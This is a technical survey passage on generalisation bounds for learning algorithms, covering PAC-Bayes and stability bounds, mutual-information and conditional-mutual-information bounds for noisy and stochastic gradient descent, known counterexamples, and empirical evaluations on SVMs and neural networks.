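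London's theorem requires uniform stability γ of the mean loss and, as in the second result of Elisseeff and colleagues, a limit ρ on the effect of changing one of the seed's T parts. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, the mean gap over seeds from Q is then at most

γ + √(2[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2/δ)]·[(1 + 2nγ)²/n + 4Tρ²]).

London verifies both conditions for smooth, strongly convex losses with decreasing step sizes. With λ = 0.1, G = 1 and n = T = 10,000, γ and ρ are both at most 0.002. The bound at δ = 0.05 is 1.56 even under uniform sampling, where the KL divergence is zero. Like the 2002 bound, it contains a term of order √n·γ.

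Zhou, Lei and Kabán (2023), in *Toward Better PAC-Bayes Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, reduce this term to order γ̄ ln² n, where γ̄ is the mean over seeds of the stability for each seed. Instead of the condition on ρ, they require that the stability for a random seed is rarely far above its mean. SGD on convex losses meets this requirement even without strong convexity or smoothness. The KL divergence multiplies their whole bound, whereas it appears under a square root in London's, so London's bound can be tighter when Q is very far from P. They do not specify the constants, but with all of them set to 1, their bound in the example is about 0.51.

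## Noise at every training step, real or only in the proof

An algorithm that trains in many small steps can add Gaussian noise at any of them. Noise in the early steps often reduces accuracy less than the same noise on the final output, because later steps partly undo it. To track the effect of noise over thousands of steps, theorists mostly use mutual information, which is easy to add up across steps.

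### Mutual information between the sample and the model

Let Q̄ be the distribution of the learned parameters w when both the sample and the algorithm's own randomness vary. The mutual information between sample and output is the mean KL divergence of Q_S from Q̄,

I(S; w) = E KL(Q_S‖Q̄),

with the mean over samples. It is zero when the output ignores the data, and large when the output narrows down which sample produced it.

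The proof that it limits the gap reuses an inequality from the PAC-Bayes theorem, E_Q F ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P exp F. Put Q = Q_S, P = Q̄ and F = t(R(w) − R_S(w)) for a constant t > 0, and average over samples. A draw from Q̄ is independent of S, so Hoeffding's argument bounds the mean of exp F by exp(t²L²/(8n)). The mean gap is therefore at most I/t + tL²/(8n), and the best t gives

|E[R(w) − R_S(w)]| ≤ L√(I(S; w)/(2n)).

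Most papers write the right-hand side as √(2R²I/n), where R measures the spread of the loss (not the expected error) and equals L/2 for a loss in [0, L]. Russo and Zou proved the first bound of this kind in *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015). In *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (2017), Xu and Raginsky extended it from finitely many candidate models to arbitrary parameter vectors.

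The majority vote over 10,001 labels shows what this adds to stability. It has γ = 1 but only two possible outputs, so I ≤ ln 2 and the mean gap is at most 0.0059. For coin-flip labels, the mean gap is actually 0.004.

Mutual information, like other averages over samples, gives only a weak guarantee for a single sample. Xu and Raginsky bound the absolute gap in a single run by L√(2(I/δ + ln(2/δ))/n), with probability at least 1 − δ. With I = 1, L = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.15, while the bound on the mean gap is 0.007.

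### Infinite information and how noise limits it

For a deterministic algorithm with a continuous output, the bound is usually useless. Suppose the algorithm returns the mean of n numbers drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. Each sample determines a single output, and Q̄ gives every single point probability zero, so the KL divergence is infinite for every sample. Rounding the mean to three decimals leaves at most 1,001 possible outputs, so I ≤ 6.9, and with n = 10,000 and L = 1 the bound is 0.019.

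Gaussian noise on the output also makes the information finite. Among all fixed reference distributions, Q̄ has the smallest mean KL divergence from Q_S, so replacing it by the Gaussian centred on E A(S) can only increase the result:

I(S; A(S) + ξ) ≤ V(A)/(2σ²),

where V(A) is again the mean squared distance of A(S) from its own mean. The mean gap of the noisy model is then at most (L/(2σ))√(V(A)/n). Since V(A) ≤ n c_A², this never exceeds L c_A/(2σ), the bound that Pinsker's inequality gave for neighbouring samples, and it can be far smaller. When the algorithm averages 10,000 numbers in [0, 1] with variance 0.01 and adds noise with σ = 0.001, the information bound is 0.005 and the total variation bound 0.040.

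In *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019) measure the information between the output and each single example, which in many cases is finite without added noise. The mean of n normally distributed numbers has infinite mutual information with the whole sample but only about 1/(2n) with any one number. For a loss in [0, 1] and n = 10,000, the generalisation bound is then 0.005.

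Conditional mutual information (CMI), introduced by Steinke and Zakynthinou, is defined using n pairs of examples. A fair coin flip for each pair decides which example goes into the training set. CMI measures how much information the output gives about the flips when all 2n examples are known, and is at most n ln 2. The corresponding bound on the mean gap is L√(2·CMI/n), which is vacuous when CMI reaches that maximum. *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) uses a random subset of m flips instead of all n, and divides by m instead of n.

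### Langevin dynamics

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) is SGD with fresh Gaussian noise in every step:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η_t g_t + ξ_t, with ξ_t normal with covariance σ_t²I,

where g_t is the gradient on one or more training examples. The usual choice is σ_t² = 2η_t/β. With small steps and enough time, w then approaches a draw from the Gibbs distribution at inverse temperature β.

How much the noise accumulates depends on the curvature of the loss. With η = 0.01 and β = 1,000, each step adds noise with standard deviation 0.0045 per coordinate. Over 100,000 steps, this accumulates to a standard deviation of 1.4 in a direction where the loss is flat. If the loss instead curves like w²/2, each step also shrinks the earlier noise by 1%, so the standard deviation levels off at about 0.03.

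Mou, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization Bounds of SGLD for Non-convex Learning*, describe why noise helps when the loss is not convex. Suppose the loss has two valleys with a ridge between them. If training comes close to the ridge, changing one example can tip the next step to the other side, so that the runs with and without the change end in different valleys. With noise, both runs have nearly the same probability of landing on a given side. The random choice of examples in ordinary SGD is not smooth enough for this, so Hardt and colleagues had to assume very small later steps in their proofs.

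Pensia, Jog and Loh (2018), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Noisy, Iterative Algorithms*, add up the information step by step. By the chain rule, the information in the whole path is the sum over steps of what each new w_{t+1} tells about the sample to someone who already knows w_1, …, w_t. That person lacks only the gradient. If gradients have length at most G, the gradient moves the centre of the Gaussian by at most η_tG, which contributes at most η_t²G²/(2σ_t²). In total

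I(S; w_T) ≤ Σ η_t²G²/(2σ_t²) = ¼βG² Σ η_t,

where the second expression uses the Langevin choice of noise. The mean gap is therefore at most LG√(β Σ η_t/(8n)).

The proof does not require convexity or smoothness. It covers any function of the path, such as the average of all parameter vectors. It also allows non-uniform sampling of the examples, as long as the sampling does not depend on the parameters. The proof extends to momentum if noise is also added to the velocity, since the velocity and parameters together form one longer vector.

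For convex losses, Pensia and colleagues also work out the effect on accuracy. If the loss lies in [0, 1], gradients have length at most 1 and training starts within distance 1 of a minimiser, their bound on the excess error tends to 1.4(d/n)^(1/4) as the number of steps grows. This is 0.45 for d = 100 parameters and n = 10,000 examples. The stability bound for the penalised minimiser gave 0.02 for any d.

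Mou and colleagues compare two neighbouring samples instead, and for full gradients the calculation is short. At the same w, the two training gradients differ by at most 2G/n, so the KL divergence grows by at most (2η_tG/n)²/(2σ_t²) = βη_tG²/n² per step. Adding over steps and applying Pinsker's inequality gives

γ ≤ (LG/n)√(½β Σ η_t)

for the loss averaged over the noise. This is smaller than the information bound by a factor of √n/2, because each step is compared with the same step on a neighbouring sample rather than with a step that uses no data at all. With single-example gradients, Mou and colleagues obtain the same order, plus a term k₀/n for the first k₀ steps, in which η_t still exceeds 1/(βG²).

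They also prove a PAC-Bayes bound for training with the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². Its order is

√((β/n) Σ_k η_k e^(−λ(T_N − T_k)/2) E‖g_k‖²),

where T_k is the sum of the first k step sizes and N is the number of steps. The rate in n is slower than that of the stability bound, but the bound uses the actual gradient lengths, and the penalty makes it forget early steps. If the gradients keep a constant length, the sum levels off instead of growing with training time.

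### Bounds that do not grow with training time

If SGLD has run long enough to reach the Gibbs distribution, the bounds for that distribution apply and do not depend on time. But convergence can take exponentially long in the number of parameters. Other bounds that level off with time contain factors such as e^(4βC), where C bounds the loss. For β = 100 and C = 0.7, that factor exceeds 10¹²¹.

*Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics* (Harel, Wolanowsky et al., 2025) avoids both problems by using a form of the second law of thermodynamics. Let p_t be the distribution of the parameters at time t, and let G_β be a distribution that the training dynamics leave unchanged. Then KL(p_t‖G_β) never increases with t, because each training step applies the same random map to both distributions, and KL divergence, like total variation distance, cannot grow under post-processing.

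Suppose training starts from a draw from π, and G_β has density exp(−βF(w))/Z relative to π, where F ≥ 0 is the training loss and Z normalises. Then

KL(p_t‖π) = KL(p_t‖G_β) − βE_{p_t}F − ln Z,

and by the second law the first term is at most KL(π‖G_β) = βE_πF + ln Z. The unknown Z cancels:

KL(p_t‖π) ≤ β(E_πF − E_{p_t}F) ≤ βE_πF.

The divergence from the starting distribution is therefore at most β times the mean loss before training, at every time t and whether or not the process has come near equilibrium. A PAC-Bayes bound then gives, for an error measure in [0, 1] and with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, a mean gap over the noise of at most

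√((βE_πF + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

The number of parameters, the gradient lengths and the smoothness of the loss do not appear in the bound. With standard starting weights, E_πF is of order 1 for common losses.

The table compares the three approaches for n = 10,000, β = 1,000, L = G = 1, full gradients and steps of 0.01. The last column also uses an initial loss of 0.7, δ = 0.05 and a continuous-time approximation, which assumes the steps are small enough.

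| Steps | Information over the path (Pensia and colleagues) | Neighbouring samples, full gradients | Harel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.007 | 0.19 |
| 100,000 | 3.5 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| 10,000,000 | 35 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

Comparing neighbouring samples gives the smallest bound up to about 700,000 steps. The bounds in the first two columns apply only to the mean gap over samples, whereas those in the last column hold for 95% of samples.

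The result of Harel and colleagues applies to Langevin dynamics in continuous time, because the stationary distribution for finite steps is usually unknown. Adding an accept-or-reject rule after each step would restore the Gibbs distribution exactly. The result also requires regularisation that matches the starting distribution, for example a Gaussian start with the corresponding weight decay, or a uniform start in a box that the parameters cannot leave. They argue that this weight decay is tiny in practice, since its strength is divided by β. The single-draw version replaces the mean initial loss with its largest possible value, which is infinite for the logistic loss with Gaussian starting weights.

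The temperature is the main restriction. In the example, the bound stays below 1/2 only for β up to about 7,100, and at β = n it is 0.59. Like the β/n bound for the Gibbs algorithm, the bound cannot distinguish true labels from random ones, because it depends on the data only through the loss before training. Maurer and colleagues make this criticism. They sharpen the argument for low temperatures by using the training errors at higher temperatures, as in their bound for the Gibbs algorithm.

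### Noise that exists only in the proof

Most people train with SGD and do not want to add noise. Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, leave the training run unchanged and add noise only in the analysis. Next to the actual path w_t they define a virtual one,

w̃_{t+1} = w̃_t − η_t g_t + ε_t, with ε_t normal with covariance σ_t²I,

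whose gradient g_t comes from the actual parameters w_t. If both paths start together, w̃_t is w_t plus all the noise so far. The information in w̃_T is finite, so the mutual information bound applies to it. A second step then returns to w_T, at the price of the change in loss that the accumulated noise causes.

For a loss in [0, L], the theorem bounds the absolute value of the mean gap of the unperturbed output by

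L√((1/n) Σ_t (η_t²/σ_t²) E[V_t + Γ_t]) + |E[Δ_new − Δ_train]|.

V_t is the gradient variance, the mean squared distance between the gradient g_t and the gradient of the expected error at w_t. Γ_t is the gradient sensitivity, the mean squared change in the gradient of the expected error when the noise accumulated up to step t is added to w_t. Δ_new and Δ_train are the changes in loss on new data and on the training data, respectively, when all of the accumulated noise is added to w_T.

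The term Γ_t arises because the virtual path does not determine the actual one. Someone who sees only w̃_t does not know where the next gradient will be evaluated, so that gradient carries extra information about w_t. With real noise, as in SGLD, the gradient is evaluated at the noisy parameters. Neu and colleagues show that both Γ_t and the Δ terms then disappear, leaving (L/2)√((1/n) Σ (η_t²/σ_t²) E V_t). Real noise still worsens the training error, however.

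More virtual noise reduces the weight of the gradient variance in the bound but increases the change in loss at the end. The bound is therefore better when the loss is flat around w_T, because noise then changes it little. The theorem holds for every fixed sequence σ_1, …, σ_T, so one can take the best sequence without tuning the noise before training.

Neu and colleagues guarantee only modest rates. For smooth losses and one pass over the data, one example at a time, the standard step size 1/√n gives no bound that shrinks with n. Steps of size 1/n, with virtual noise of variance n^(−4/3), give a rate of n^(−1/3), or 0.046 for n = 10,000 with constants of 1. Stability gives a much smaller bound on this run. If the loss is 1-smooth and 1-Lipschitz, steps this short stretch the distance between two neighbouring runs by a factor of at most e, even without convexity, so γ is at most 0.0006. With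 √n steps on batches of √n examples and a step size of 1/√n, the rate of Neu and colleagues improves to 1/√n. All of these rates also hide a dependence on the number of parameters d. The theorem's advantage over stability is that V_t, Γ_t and the Δ terms depend on the path that SGD takes rather than on the steepest gradient anywhere.

The theorem requires noise levels and step sizes that do not depend on the run. This excludes noise adapted to the gradients seen so far, and optimisers such as Adam that rescale their steps using past gradients. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) relaxes the condition on the noise. The noise covariance at step t may depend on the actual run before that step, but not on current or future randomness. Given the past, the covariance is fixed, so the proof can still compare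 two Gaussians at each step.

However, mutual information compares the virtual path with a reference that does not depend on the sample. A covariance that depends on the run also depends on the sample, so the reference has to use a covariance of its own. The bound then contains the KL divergence between Gaussians with different covariances. For covariances σ²I and τ²I this is (d/2)(r − 1 − ln r) with r = σ²/τ². A 10% mismatch in the variance adds only 0.0023 per parameter, but with a million parameters this comes to about 2,300 in a single step. For n = 10,000 and L = 1, that already raises the bound to 0.34. This term vanishes if the reference can reproduce the covariance, for instance from public data or from the earlier part of the virtual path. Adaptive noise is therefore useful only if its covariance stays close to one that could be predicted without the sample.

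### A convex problem in which information bounds fail

Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, raise the main objection to this approach. They study full-gradient descent on convex Lipschitz losses over the unit ball. When the number of steps is of order n² and the step size is of order n^(−3/2), the stability bound of Bassily and colleagues gives an excess error of order 1/√n, the best possible rate, regardless of the number of parameters. Haghifam and colleagues prove that bounds based on mutual information cannot recover this rate, with or without Gaussian noise on the final parameters.

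In their construction each example z is a vector of d fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, and the loss is

Σᵢ z(i)w(i)² + κ⟨w, z⟩ + max{0, w(1), …, w(d)},

with a very small κ > 0. The dimension is d = 3T·2ⁿ/4, where T = 2n². A given coordinate is 0 in all n training examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so there are about 3T/4 such coordinates, which the paper calls bad.

Gradient descent starts at w = 0. The first two terms are absent from the training error on the bad coordinates, so the last term pushes these coordinates from 0 to −η, one per step, and nothing pulls them back. On the other coordinates, the first two terms keep w(i) extremely close to zero. The final vector is short, with length of order 1/√n, but we can identify the bad coordinates from its entries.

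For n = 20, there are 630 million coordinates, of which about 600 are bad, and η is 0.005. The output reveals the bad coordinates. In a pair of one training example and one fresh example, the training example is 0 on all 600, while the fresh one is 0 on all of them with probability 2⁻⁶⁰⁰. The output therefore reveals all n coin flips that determine which example in each pair is used for training, so the conditional mutual information is of order n and the bound does not shrink as n grows. The ordinary mutual information is larger, of order n³, because there are order n² bad coordinates and identifying each takes about n bits.

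Adding noise does not help, because it must hide the bad coordinates without changing the loss. With n = 20, hiding a shift of 0.005 takes noise with standard deviation σ of about 0.005 in each coordinate. In 630 million dimensions, this noise vector has length 125, although all parameters lie in the unit ball. Keeping its length at 0.1 requires σ = 0.000004, and the bad coordinates then stand out by more than a thousand standard deviations. As n grows, either the information term or the change in loss stays above a constant for every σ, even if σ is chosen with full knowledge of the distribution, while the true generalisation gap is at most of order 1/√n.

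PAC-Bayes bounds fail on the same construction, even with the reference distribution centred as well as possible. This is consistent with the bound of Rivasplata and colleagues, which applies to the noisy predictor. The argument fails at the step from the noisy predictor back to gradient descent.

Bounds based on information about single examples need a separate counterexample. Let each example be one of d = 2n² perpendicular unit vectors, with equal probability, and let the loss be −⟨w, z⟩. After n² steps of size n^(−3/2), gradient descent returns √n times the sample mean, up to projection onto the ball. For n = 10,000, this vector has an entry of about 0.01 for each example in the sample and zeros elsewhere. The generalisation gap and the bound from uniform stability are therefore both about 0.01. But given the output, each training example could be any of only about 10,000 vectors, instead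 of 200 million. The output therefore carries about ln 20,000 ≈ 9.9 nats of information about each example, and the corresponding bound exceeds 4.

### Replies to the objection

The impossibility result covers only bounds that limit the changes in loss on new data and on training data separately, by their absolute values. The theorem of Neu and colleagues contains only the difference between the two changes. Haghifam and colleagues use the stricter form because, as σ grows without limit, the information vanishes and the difference becomes the generalisation gap itself, which makes a bound containing only the difference a tautology. At moderate noise levels, though, the distinction matters. In their construction, unprojected noise raises both losses by the same amount on average, so the difference is exactly zero. Using this would require controlling the loss outside the unit ball, where it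 is unbounded, and the standard information bound does not do that. The result also assumes noise of equal strength in all directions.

The objection also does not apply to every convex problem. Haghifam and colleagues themselves give one in which the mutual information bound is within a factor of two of the true gap. *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds* (2023) goes beyond gradient descent to examine whether information bounds in convex optimisation depend on the number of parameters, as uniform convergence bounds do.

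Wang and Mao (2023), in *Sample-Conditioned Hypothesis Stability Sharpens Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, trace the failure to a different step, where the usual proof multiplies the information by the range of the loss, which does not shrink with n. They instead apply the same inequality to the difference in loss between two neighbouring outputs, so a stability constant replaces the range.

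In their main version, w comes from S and w⁽ⁱ⁾ from the neighbouring sample S⁽ⁱ⁾, in which zᵢ′ replaces zᵢ. A fair coin picks zᵢ or zᵢ′. Let Iᵢ be the information that the picked example gives about the coin to someone who knows both outputs. In other words, Iᵢ measures how well one can tell which of the two models trained on that example. If uniform stability γ holds for every seed, then

|E[R(w) − R_S(w)]| ≤ (√2·γ/n) Σᵢ √Iᵢ.

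One coin contains at most ln 2 of information, so the bound never exceeds 1.18γ. In the counterexample with perpendicular unit vectors, the bound is at most about 0.012, compared with more than 4 before.

This removes the contradiction, but all of the improvement comes from γ. The exchange argument already bounds the mean gap by γ without any information theory, and 1.18γ is slightly worse. The information factor helps only when Iᵢ is below 1/2. In an extreme case, the algorithm returns the product of n fair signs, with n ≥ 2 and loss 1 − wz. Flipping any sign flips the output, so γ = 2, the full range of the loss. Yet it is impossible to tell from the two outputs which one was trained on a given sign, so every Iᵢ is zero and the bound gives the true gap of 0.

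Wang and Mao also replace γ by weaker constants, which they call sample-conditioned hypothesis stability. These restrict the worst case to outputs and examples that can occur together, or replace it by a mean. One version uses γ₄, the root mean square change in loss at the exchanged training example, which is essentially the mean-square stability of Yuan and Li at that point. The bound is then

(γ/n) Σᵢ Iᵢ + 0.72γ₄²/γ.

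For the majority vote on coin-flip labels, replacing one label changes the winner with probability 0.004. The bound is 0.0056, hardly better than the 0.0059 from plain mutual information.

Wang and Mao also state the bound with the ordinary information I(w; zᵢ), which is not conditioned on the neighbouring output, in place of Iᵢ, but this version needs a correction. Suppose the algorithm returns the mean of 100 fair signs, again with loss 1 − wz. Then γ = 0.02, I(w; zᵢ) is about 0.005, and the stated bound is 0.002, but the true mean gap is 0.01. Conditioning on the neighbouring output makes the inequality hold, because that output shows how far the single example moved the model.

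## What the bounds give when computed on real data

Computing a bound requires a value for every quantity in it. The training error comes from the data, but a stability constant such as c_A has to come from a proof, and estimating an information term takes many training runs. Of three experimental studies, one obtained its values from a proof, one from repeated training, and one from a heuristic calibration.

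### Support vector machines under strong and weak regularisation

A proof gives c_A for the support vector machine, so Rivasplata and colleagues could evaluate their theorem for these classifiers with Gaussian noise on their weights. They used five datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of benchmark data, training on 80% of the examples in each and testing on the rest. They report results for the smallest dataset, PIM (768 examples, 8 features), and the largest, RIN (7,200 examples, 20 features). The other three mostly behaved the same way.

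The experiments used classifiers with a Gaussian kernel and covered seven kernel widths and seven values of C, the weight on the hinge losses. Since C = 1/(λn), a small C means strong regularisation. C ranged from 1/256 to 4 times the reciprocal of the data's variance in feature space. With a Gaussian kernel this variance is at most 1, so the smallest C was at least 1/256, or about 0.004.

The bounds of Bousquet and Elisseeff and of Liu and colleagues were vacuous for almost every combination. Both add a stability term to the hinge loss, and no value of C keeps both terms small. A small C gives small scores, which put the hinge loss far above the training error rate, while a large C gives a reasonable hinge loss but too large a stability term. On RIN, which has 5,760 training examples, the Bousquet and Elisseeff bound at δ = 0.05 adds about 1.5 to the hinge loss even for C = 0.004. The bound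 of Liu and colleagues adds only 0.10 at that value of C, but it adds more than 1 once C exceeds about 0.045.

The new bound starts from the noisy classifier's error rate on the training data, so small scores do not weaken it if the noise is even smaller. Because c_A ≤ 2C, keeping the stability term in the bound on the KL divergence at 0.01 requires σ to be about 31C. For C = 0.004, σ is 0.12, and a score of 1 lies eight standard deviations from zero. For C = 1, σ is 31, and the noise gives a score of 1 the wrong sign 49% of the time. Consistent with this, the computed bound was informative under strong regularisation and loosened as C grew.

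Rivasplata and colleagues also computed the PAC-Bayes bound with its reference distribution centred at the origin. This bound does not require the algorithm to be stable, and it hardly changed with C. On PIM, the stability bound was smaller at almost every setting with C below 0.5. On RIN, it was smaller only for low values of C and some kernel widths. Anyone can compute both bounds and keep the smaller, provided they use δ/2 in place of δ for each.

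On RIN, the stability bound was more useful for choosing C and the kernel width. The classifiers with its lowest values had a test error of about 0.12, much lower than that of the classifiers with the lowest values of the other bound. On PIM, the bound at the origin sometimes fell below the measured test error, but this discrepancy disappeared once Rivasplata and colleagues allowed for sampling error in the test set. The set had only 154 examples, so a measured error rate near 25% has a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points. They show results for a single split of each dataset and state that other splits gave qualitatively the same results.

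They suggested neural networks as the next application, if someone could find c_A for networks trained by SGD.

### Information in the predictions

Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021), in *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, avoid needing c_A by using a model's predictions instead of its parameters. They start with n pairs of examples, and a fair coin Uᵢ decides which member of pair i goes into the training set. Conditional mutual information (CMI) measures how well someone who knows all the pairs can tell from the learned parameters which members were chosen. Their functional version replaces the parameters with the model's predictions on the 2n inputs. The predictions can be computed from the parameters, so the functional version is never larger than CMI.

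An algorithm's predictions can carry far less information about the training set than its parameters do. Suppose an algorithm learns a cut-off between 0 and 1 and writes its whole training set into the distant decimals of that number. The parameter then reveals every coin flip that selected the training set, and the CMI bound on the mean gap is 1.18, which is vacuous. But the extra decimals barely affect the predictions. Cut-offs have VC dimension 1, and for such a family Harutyunyan and colleagues bound the information in the predictions by ln(2en), or 10.9 for n = 10,000. The mean gap is then at most 0.047.

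The bound needs the predictions on both members of each pair. An algorithm that memorises its training examples and gives one constant answer everywhere else has a large gap, but its predictions on unseen inputs reveal nothing about the coins. The most useful form treats the pairs one at a time. Let Iᵢ be the information that the two predictions on pair i give about Uᵢ, for a fixed set of pairs. For losses in [0, 1],

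|mean gap| ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ E √(2Iᵢ).

Harutyunyan and colleagues prove that this version is the tightest in a family whose other members group the pairs into larger sets. It is also the easiest to compute, because Iᵢ involves only two predictions and one coin.

### A theorem for stable deterministic algorithms

If replacing an example always changes the predictions slightly, exact predictions may still reveal the coin completely. To turn stability into a bound, Harutyunyan and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the predictions, in the proof only. Let s be the root mean square change in the prediction at a training example when a fresh example replaces it. Suppose predictions have k coordinates and the loss is G-Lipschitz in the prediction. With noise of standard deviation σ, the information term is at most s/σ. Removing the noise changes the gap by at most 2Gσ√k. The best σ gives

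|mean gap| ≤ 2√2 · k^(1/4) · √(Gs).

Under the same assumptions, the exchange argument gives a tighter bound, Gs. For G = k = 1 and s = 0.01, the theorem gives 0.28 and the exchange argument gives 0.01.

The theorem's second part bounds the mean squared gap by 32/n plus a term with a factor of 12^(3/2), or about 42. The bound also depends on how much predictions change at new inputs and at the other training inputs. If all these changes are at most 1/n and n = 10,000, it limits the root mean square gap to 0.77, while the older bound for pointwise hypothesis stability gives 0.019. The noise argument is therefore useful mainly for showing that information bounds can cover deterministic algorithms at all.

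### Networks trained many times

The experiments estimate Iᵢ directly, without using this theorem, by training the same network many times with fresh coins and counting how often each prediction occurs with each value of the coin.

The first task was to distinguish handwritten 4s from 9s in MNIST, a standard set of digit images. The network had four convolutional layers and about 200,000 parameters, and a fixed random seed made training deterministic. For each of four training-set sizes between 75 and 4,000, Harutyunyan and colleagues drew five sets of pairs and trained 30 networks on each. The bound was informative even with 75 examples. Widening the network to about 3 million parameters barely changed the results, as expected, since the bound does not depend on how the network produces its predictions internally.

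The second task was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a large image network already trained on another dataset. With 20,000 training examples, the mean gap was 5% and the bound was 16%. The bound was also about three times the gap with fewer examples.

The square root accounts for much of this factor. Suppose one member of a pair is always classified correctly, and the other is always classified correctly when the network has trained on it but only half the time otherwise. This pair contributes 0.25 to the mean gap and 0.66 to the bound. If the other example is misclassified 10% of the time when unseen, the contributions are 0.05 and 0.27. The bound therefore exceeds the gap by a larger factor when training on an example has a smaller effect.

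Estimation error also raises the bound. With 30 runs, some association between predictions and coins appears by chance. A prediction that is right half the time, independently of the coin, still adds about 0.15 for its pair on average. This may be one reason the bound was large in the first epochs of training, when the gap was tiny. Harutyunyan and colleagues also point out that predictions can reveal whether an example was in the training set even when a model generalises well, which would make the bound large too.

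They also trained with SGLD to compare their prediction-based bound with an earlier one by Negrea and co-workers, which uses the parameters and the variance of the gradients. On the digit task, the earlier bound was better up to epoch 12. By epoch 16, when test accuracy levelled off, the earlier bound had become much larger, while the prediction-based bound stayed close to the generalisation gap. On CIFAR-10, the prediction-based bound was already better after one epoch, when it was 0.1, the earlier bound was 0.45 and the gap was about 0.02.

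The inequality bounds the mean gap, so none of these values is a guarantee for a single trained network. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 40 networks trained on splits of a single set of pairs. Computing the bound also requires 2n labelled examples, half of which each network never sees. The error measured on those unseen examples is a far better guide to a network's performance than the bound. With 20,000 of them, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit on the network's expected error that is only 0.009 above its measured error, at 95% confidence.

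Information about single examples also cannot give a guarantee for one sample. *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) devotes a chapter to such formal limits. An algorithm could toss a coin to decide whether to return a model that is right on the whole sample or one that is wrong on the whole sample, with both models wrong on half of all inputs. The model is then equally likely to be right or wrong on any single training example, so every Iᵢ is zero. The mean gap is also zero, as the bound requires, but the gap on every sample is either 1/2 or −1/2.

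### Training errors at high temperature

The study by Maurer and colleagues, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, needs neither a stability constant nor held-out data in principle. It concerns the Gibbs algorithm, which draws parameters with density proportional to exp(−βR_S(w)) relative to a fixed distribution π. Let r(β) be the mean training error of such a draw, and let Z(β) be the mean of exp(−βR_S(w)) over π. The derivative of −ln Z(β) is r(β), and −ln Z(0) = 0, so

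−ln Z(β) = ∫₀^β r(t) dt.

The log-density of the Gibbs distribution relative to π is −βR_S(w) − ln Z(β). Its mean over the Gibbs distribution is the KL divergence that a PAC-Bayes bound needs:

KL(G_β‖π) = ∫₀^β (r(t) − r(β)) dt.

This is the area between the curve of training errors and its final level. The curve never rises, because its slope is minus the variance of the training error among the draws. Physicists have long used the formula, but Maurer and colleagues found that researchers studying generalisation had rarely used it.

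At small β (high temperature), the algorithm only mildly prefers parameters that fit the training data. Suppose n = 8,000 and δ = 0.01, and the mean training error falls in a straight line from 0.5 at β = 0 to zero at β = 1,000. The area under the curve is then 250, and the bound on the mean expected error is 0.032 at β = 1,000 and every larger β. If the error reaches zero only at β = 30,000, the area is 7,500 and the bound is 0.61. The final training error is zero in both cases, so the difference between the bounds comes from the earlier part of the curve.

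A large network can fit both true and random labels at low temperature (large β). But few parameter vectors fit random labels, so the training error on them stays high until β is large enough to outweigh those vectors' small probability under π.

Maurer and colleagues compared true and random labels on 8,000 MNIST images, with the digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other. For a network with two hidden layers, the training error on true labels fell from 0.5 to 0.17 at β = 500 and to 0.1 at β = 1,000. With random labels, it did not reach 0.1 until about β = 64,000.

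### Calibration against random labels

Nobody can sample exactly from the Gibbs distribution of a neural network, so Maurer and colleagues approximated it with SGLD and a related method. They used nine temperatures, with β from 0 to 64,000, and estimated the mean training error at each from a running average. They then replaced the integral of the mean training error over β with a sum of rectangles, each as high as the curve at its left edge. Because the curve falls as β increases, this overestimates the integral.

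The larger problem is the distance between the distribution SGLD samples from and the true Gibbs distribution. Their theorem includes this approximation error, but its constants are unknown. Even with those constants set to 1, step sizes would have to be of order 10⁻⁷ for a fully connected network with 392,500 parameters, while the experiments used 0.005 or 0.01.

They therefore calibrate the result. They train the same network on the same images with random labels and compute the area Ā for that run. The expected error on random binary labels is 1/2, so a correct bound must be at least 1/2. They find the smallest factor by which they can multiply Ā and still keep the bound at or above 1/2 at every temperature, then multiply the area A for the true labels by the same factor. The reported factors lie between 0.08 and 0.89, so calibration lowers the bound in every reported case.

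| Data and network | Calibration factor | Test error, SGLD | Calibrated bound | Test error, ordinary SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two hidden layers | 0.77 | 0.050 | 0.086 | 0.036 |
| MNIST, three hidden layers | 0.26 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.036 |
| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet-5) | 0.08 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers | 0.89 | 0.172 | 0.227 | 0.142 |
| CIFAR-10, three hidden layers | 0.24 | 0.178 | 0.281 | 0.142 |
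| CIFAR-10, convolutional (VGG-16) | 0.18 | 0.090 | 0.203 | 0.093 |

All rows use 8,000 training examples and two classes, which for CIFAR-10 are animals and vehicles. The bounds lie above the test error in every row, and they rank the three networks correctly on both datasets. The bounds at β = 1,000 already give the same ranking. They also lie above the test errors of ordinary SGD, although no theorem guarantees this.

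The calibration assumes that the KL divergences for true and random labels have the same ratio as the two areas, and that the PAC-Bayes bound is tight for random labels. The PAC-Bayes theorem implies only that, with high probability, the KL divergence for random labels is at least large enough to give a bound of 1/2. At the temperature that determines the factor, the calibrated area equals this minimum. If the bound is not tight, the real divergence is larger, and the calibrated figure for true labels is too low to be a valid bound.

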